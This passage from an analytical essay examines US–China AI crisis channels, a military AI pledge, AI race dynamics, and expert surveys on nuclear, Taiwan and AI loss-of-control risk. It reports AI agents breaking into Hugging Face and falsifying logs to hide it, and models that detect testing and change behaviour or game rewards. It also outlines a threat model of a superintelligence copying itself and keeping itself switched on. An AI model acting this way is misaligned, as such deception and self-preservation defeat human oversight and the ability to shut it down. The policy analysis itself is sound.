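Late reporting could even make the channel harmful. Suppose one in ten intrusions by a rival's AI agents is deliberate, and the rival never reports the deliberate ones. If it reports 90% of its accidents within a day, an intrusion still unreported by then has a 53% chance of being deliberate. If it reports only 20% that quickly, the chance is 12%. A government that overestimates how well its rival's reporting works will overestimate the chance that an unreported intrusion was deliberate. OpenAI did not discover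 the Australian breach until a review about two months later, so Washington could not have warned anyone in the first days.

The evidence may also be unreliable. According to VOA, Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A rival might reasonably doubt an explanation based on records that the agents could have changed. The two governments would have to agree in advance on which records to keep and how to share them without revealing how a company's models work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

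### What "involved" means

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement covers more decisions than the 2024 statement but asks less of the people who make them.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Written accounts from both governments | Bessent's television interview |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or "major military actions" |
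| Role for people | Control | Involvement |
| Way to check compliance | None announced | None announced |

The two halves of Bessent's sentence don't match. Both navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. Taken literally, a promise to involve a person in every military decision would require them to turn off the automatic mode. The narrower version, about major actions, is more realistic, but nobody has said which actions are major. A single strike on a missile launcher might seem minor to the commander who ordered it and very serious to the government that lost the launcher.

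Human involvement is also a low standard. The strike on the school in Minab would have met it, because several people had reviewed the target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether either side was keeping the promise. A missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, whereas the victim of a dangerous manoeuvre at sea can see the breach. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice. The governments could at least publish the rules they give their forces and describe how they train the people who review targets. That would not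 prove compliance, but it would let each side ask more precise questions.

Both militaries are still moving towards more autonomy. Frudd reports that on 30 September, days after Xi left Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in the American armed forces have not passed. The command could operate without breaking the Shenzhen agreement as Bessent describes it.

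### Tools without a Cuban missile crisis

On a hopeful reading, the US and Chinese governments are preparing to communicate in a crisis before one occurs, whereas the US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI incident channel was agreed less than four years after ChatGPT's release made powerful language models widely known, while the hotline came 14 years after the first Soviet atomic test. The two governments had also decided in May to open a dialogue, before the summer's AI agent incidents, although those incidents probably made the channel seem more urgent. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who sees the attention to lower-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship.

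Comparing the dates makes the present look better than it is, though, because Washington and Beijing could copy a model that was over 60 years old, while Washington and Moscow had none. The 1963 hotline also began operating ten weeks after the two sides signed the agreement, but ten weeks after the September summit, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced that the AI channel was working.

During the Cuban crisis, both leaders waited for messages while forces moved, so they asked for a faster way to send them. Trump and Xi have had no comparable experience with AI, which may help explain why their agreements are so vague. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested at a panel covered by VOA that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship can support.

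Politics could also undo what the two countries have agreed. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump's term ends in January 2029. The AI dialogue also began inside trade negotiations, so a dispute over chips or rare earths could interrupt it. American and Soviet naval officers had a separate forum, which helped their meetings continue through the worst years of the 1980s.

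How much the tools reduce the danger depends heavily on how often they work in a crisis. In the earlier example, a rivalry with 38 quiet years and three crises over Taiwan had a total risk of war of about 30%. If a working channel halves the 10% risk in each crisis, the total falls to 17% if the channel works every time, 24% if it works half the time, and 27% if it works one time in five. The record of calls to Beijing since 1999 makes the two less reliable cases more plausible than the first.

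Before a crisis, the governments could send test messages, as the hotline's operators did every hour, and run drills based on the records of the Hugging Face intrusion. These exercises would reveal missing contacts and companies that are slow to respond, but they could not show whether Chinese officials would answer when they were angry.

Whether Beijing would answer a hotline call may depend on whose AI caused the incident. If an American agent turned up in a Chinese military network, Chinese leaders would want reassurance, as they apparently did when Milley called. If a Chinese agent entered an American network during a confrontation over Taiwan, Washington would want an explanation, and Beijing might not answer.

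## Expert estimates of war and of losing control of AI

A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful only while the company running an AI agent can still find the agent and switch it off. During the first Cold War, governments lost bombs and misread radar screens, but their warheads could not copy themselves. The danger that the rivals will lose control of AI while competing to build it therefore has no close parallel before 1991.

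In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that a country racing to superintelligence takes three risks: its rival may win, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third could end with AI ruling both countries or with human extinction.

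### How developers could lose control

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that scores well. The score is only a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers can observe what a system does in tests, but they mostly do not know why, so they cannot be sure it will behave the same way once people are using it. The best models can often detect when they are being tested, and some adjust their behaviour.

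A system with the wrong goal could do great harm without any hostility to people. Having more money and computing power helps with almost any goal, as does staying switched on, so Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human ones would copy itself to other computers and persuade people to leave it running. They cite OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face as evidence that models already break rules in pursuit of reward, but a model that does this is still far from one that nobody can shut down.

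### Why a race could make this more likely

Suppose a company could reduce the chance of losing control of its next model from 5% to 2% by testing it for three more months. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the company can run the tests and still finish first. If the rival is two months behind and would release its own model with a 5% risk, waiting lets the rival win and exposes the world to the 5% risk anyway, so even a company that cares about safety has a reason to skip the tests.

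More competitors make the problem worse. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one will release it is about 40%. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

The argument that competition reduces safety work is stronger than the evidence that it has done so. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models, down from months. The same month, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both are signs of pressure, but they don't show that shorter tests missed anything dangerous. Much of the pressure came from other American companies, so a truce with China would not remove it.

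The rivalry with China matters more for regulation. The Trump administration and other critics of AI rules argue that they would make the United States lose ground to its competitors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

### The replies

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same logic, arguing in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack as it fell behind and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the current administration would do so.

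Some researchers doubt that the danger is close. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), Emerson Brooking predicts that AI will soon reach something like a ceiling, because its progress has required exponentially more computing power and energy. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes an early ceiling less likely, because it was not caused by faster growth in compute.

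James Fearon raises a more basic doubt, asking how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real threat. Their answer is fair, but it shows only that the danger is possible. They also quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all.

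Others think the United States could safely slow down because China would slow down too. Hyams, a former technology executive who sits on the board of a group campaigning for AI safeguards, notes that Chinese companies own an estimated 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and learn much of what they know from American models. He is probably right that China would slow down. But in Li Gan's model of a pause, a follower that learns from the leader also slows down but eventually catches up, so the United States would have to accept a shrinking lead.

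The most hopeful reply is that a shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. During the first Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. China's leaders also have their own reasons to worry. Hyams reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule and called for tighter control.

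Sharing safety methods for AI would be harder than sharing locks for bombs. A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, but a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably could also make the AI a better weapon.

### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe

The largest survey of expert estimates of nuclear risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, and its partners. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nuclear specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, between March and May 2024. It asked them for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. It also put the question to members of the American public.

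| Group | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Spread evenly over 21 years, the specialists' median is about 0.24% a year and the superforecasters' is about 0.05%. Both are well below the 0.5% to 2% in the earlier examples, but those examples covered any war between the rivals, while this question excluded wars in which nuclear weapons killed fewer than 10 million people.

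The US–China rivalry accounts for only part of the total risk. Williams and colleagues asked which rivalry would be to blame if a catastrophe occurred. The median probability given to the US and China was 15% among the 12 specialists who had chosen to answer questions about that rivalry, and 10% among the other 98. Ten percent of the 5% total is 0.5%, a rough estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe between the two countries by 2045.

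The median respondent would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is one way AI might weaken deterrence. In a second survey that summer, the researchers asked about a policy under which the five oldest nuclear powers would jointly assess AI in nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk models there. The median specialist thought this would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. Their estimates for a crisis communications network were higher, at 25% and 15%. Most respondents therefore seem to have seen AI in nuclear command as a real but secondary part of the danger, though they answered before the rapid progress of 2026.

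### The chance of losing control of AI

Estimates for AI vary even more. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. As a group, they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, according to Rendall and colleagues.

The 2047 date already looks late. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025 for *Welcome to 2036*, and 58% expected AI to match or exceed human abilities at any task by 2036. Few respondents were AI researchers, however.

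Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. When they asked other respondents how likely this was to result from an inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The wording evidently changes the answer a great deal.

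In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one group of superforecasters about both AI and nuclear weapons, and also asked specialists in each field. The table gives the median answers.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

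The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the greater danger, while the specialists' estimates were higher for AI. But the nuclear and AI specialists were different people, and only 12 nuclear specialists answered. People who take a danger seriously are also more likely to make a career of studying it, which could raise specialists' estimates in both fields.

Some of the tournament's forecasts about AI progress can now be checked. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, for advances that later happened, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to give their low estimates of AI risk less weight, but someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve could still be right that people will keep control of it.

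More discussion does not seem to close the gap. In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for several weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that would threaten humanity's survival or future was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

### The chance of war over Taiwan

Surveys about Taiwan cover shorter periods, but their questions differ widely. Williams and colleagues asked for probabilities, while Aylward and colleagues asked strategists whether they expected an event to happen. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) asked 79 American China specialists and former officials in December 2025 whether the risk had changed. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked more than 600 American foreign policy experts about 2026.

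| Survey | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | China invades Taiwan by 2030 | Median of 25% from specialists, 19% from superforecasters |
| Williams and colleagues | US–China fighting kills more than 500 people in one year by 2030 | Median of 10% from specialists, 6% from superforecasters |
| Aylward and colleagues | China tries to take Taiwan by force within ten years | 70% expect it |
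| Lin and colleagues | US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years | 41% see a higher risk than a year earlier, 24% a lower one |
| CFR | A crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026 | A chance of 50% or more |

The 70% is the share of respondents who expected an attack. The average probability across all respondents could be anywhere from about 35% to about 85%. It would be about 35% if those who expected an attack thought it barely more likely than not and everyone else thought it impossible, and about 85% if the first group was certain and everyone else thought it almost as likely as not.

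The trend is more informative than the level. The share expecting an attack rose from 50% to 65% and then 70% over three yearly surveys. But such answers can change quickly. The share who expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48% to 22% in one year, perhaps because fewer people feared that Russia would use one in Ukraine. The samples are also mostly Western. According to the Atlantic Council, 231 of the strategists were American citizens, two were Taiwanese and one was Chinese.

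Judging by their two medians in the first rows, most specialists did not think an invasion would automatically become a war between the US and China. If all such fighting began with an invasion, a 25% chance of invasion and a 10% chance of fighting would mean that 40% of invasions led to fighting. But an invasion may not be the most likely way for fighting to start. In a 2024 survey by Lin, Hart and colleagues, American and Taiwanese specialists thought a blockade, or a more limited quarantine, was more likely than an invasion within five years.

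### What people thought during the first Cold War

The best-known estimate from the first Cold War is President Kennedy's. His adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in 1965 that, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later put the risk of nuclear war at no more than about one in 100. The estimates differ partly because a war could have stayed conventional, but the two men also judged the danger very differently, even though they had attended the same meetings.

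The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that if the nuclear arms race continued and spread to more countries, it was a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The race continued and China joined it, but nobody used a bomb in war. By 1997, a group of 11 nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear use in combat over the next 50 years at 29%.

Even people who agree on the odds can disagree about what to do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of Kennedy's advisers in 1962. The hawks preferred the option most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves preferred the option with the least risk of nuclear catastrophe. Officials who accept the same estimate of the risk of losing control of AI could likewise disagree about whether to race.

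### Why the estimates cannot be combined

Surveys of nuclear specialists seem to show the danger falling since 2005, but each asked about a different event.

| Year of survey | Event | Period | Median | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Any use of nuclear weapons in combat | 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | A nuclear attack | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | Until 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
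| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | Until 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |

The later surveys covered much larger disasters, which are bound to be rarer. Kennedy's odds are even less comparable, because they were for a single crisis that had already begun.

Answers from the same survey are not always consistent. The median specialist in the 2024 survey thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. If an invasion has a 25% chance, then 58% of the total risk (2.3 × 25%) comes from futures where China invades. Yet the specialists assigned only 10% to 15% of the risk to the US and China. This could be partly because an invasion would also raise the risk of war elsewhere, for instance in Korea. The larger problem is that only 36 specialists gave usable answers about the effect of an invasion, and medians from different groups need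 not agree.

Adding the chance of a nuclear catastrophe to the chance of an AI catastrophe would also be wrong, because a nuclear war that began over AI could count in both, and some estimates of AI risk include people misusing AI as well as losing control of it.

Researchers also won't soon learn from experience whose estimates are better. Suppose someone thinks the specialists' 5% and the superforecasters' 1% are equally likely to be right. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, that person should favour the superforecasters by only 51% to 49%, because both groups thought a catastrophe was unlikely. Williams and colleagues note that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, for which researchers can check many answers.
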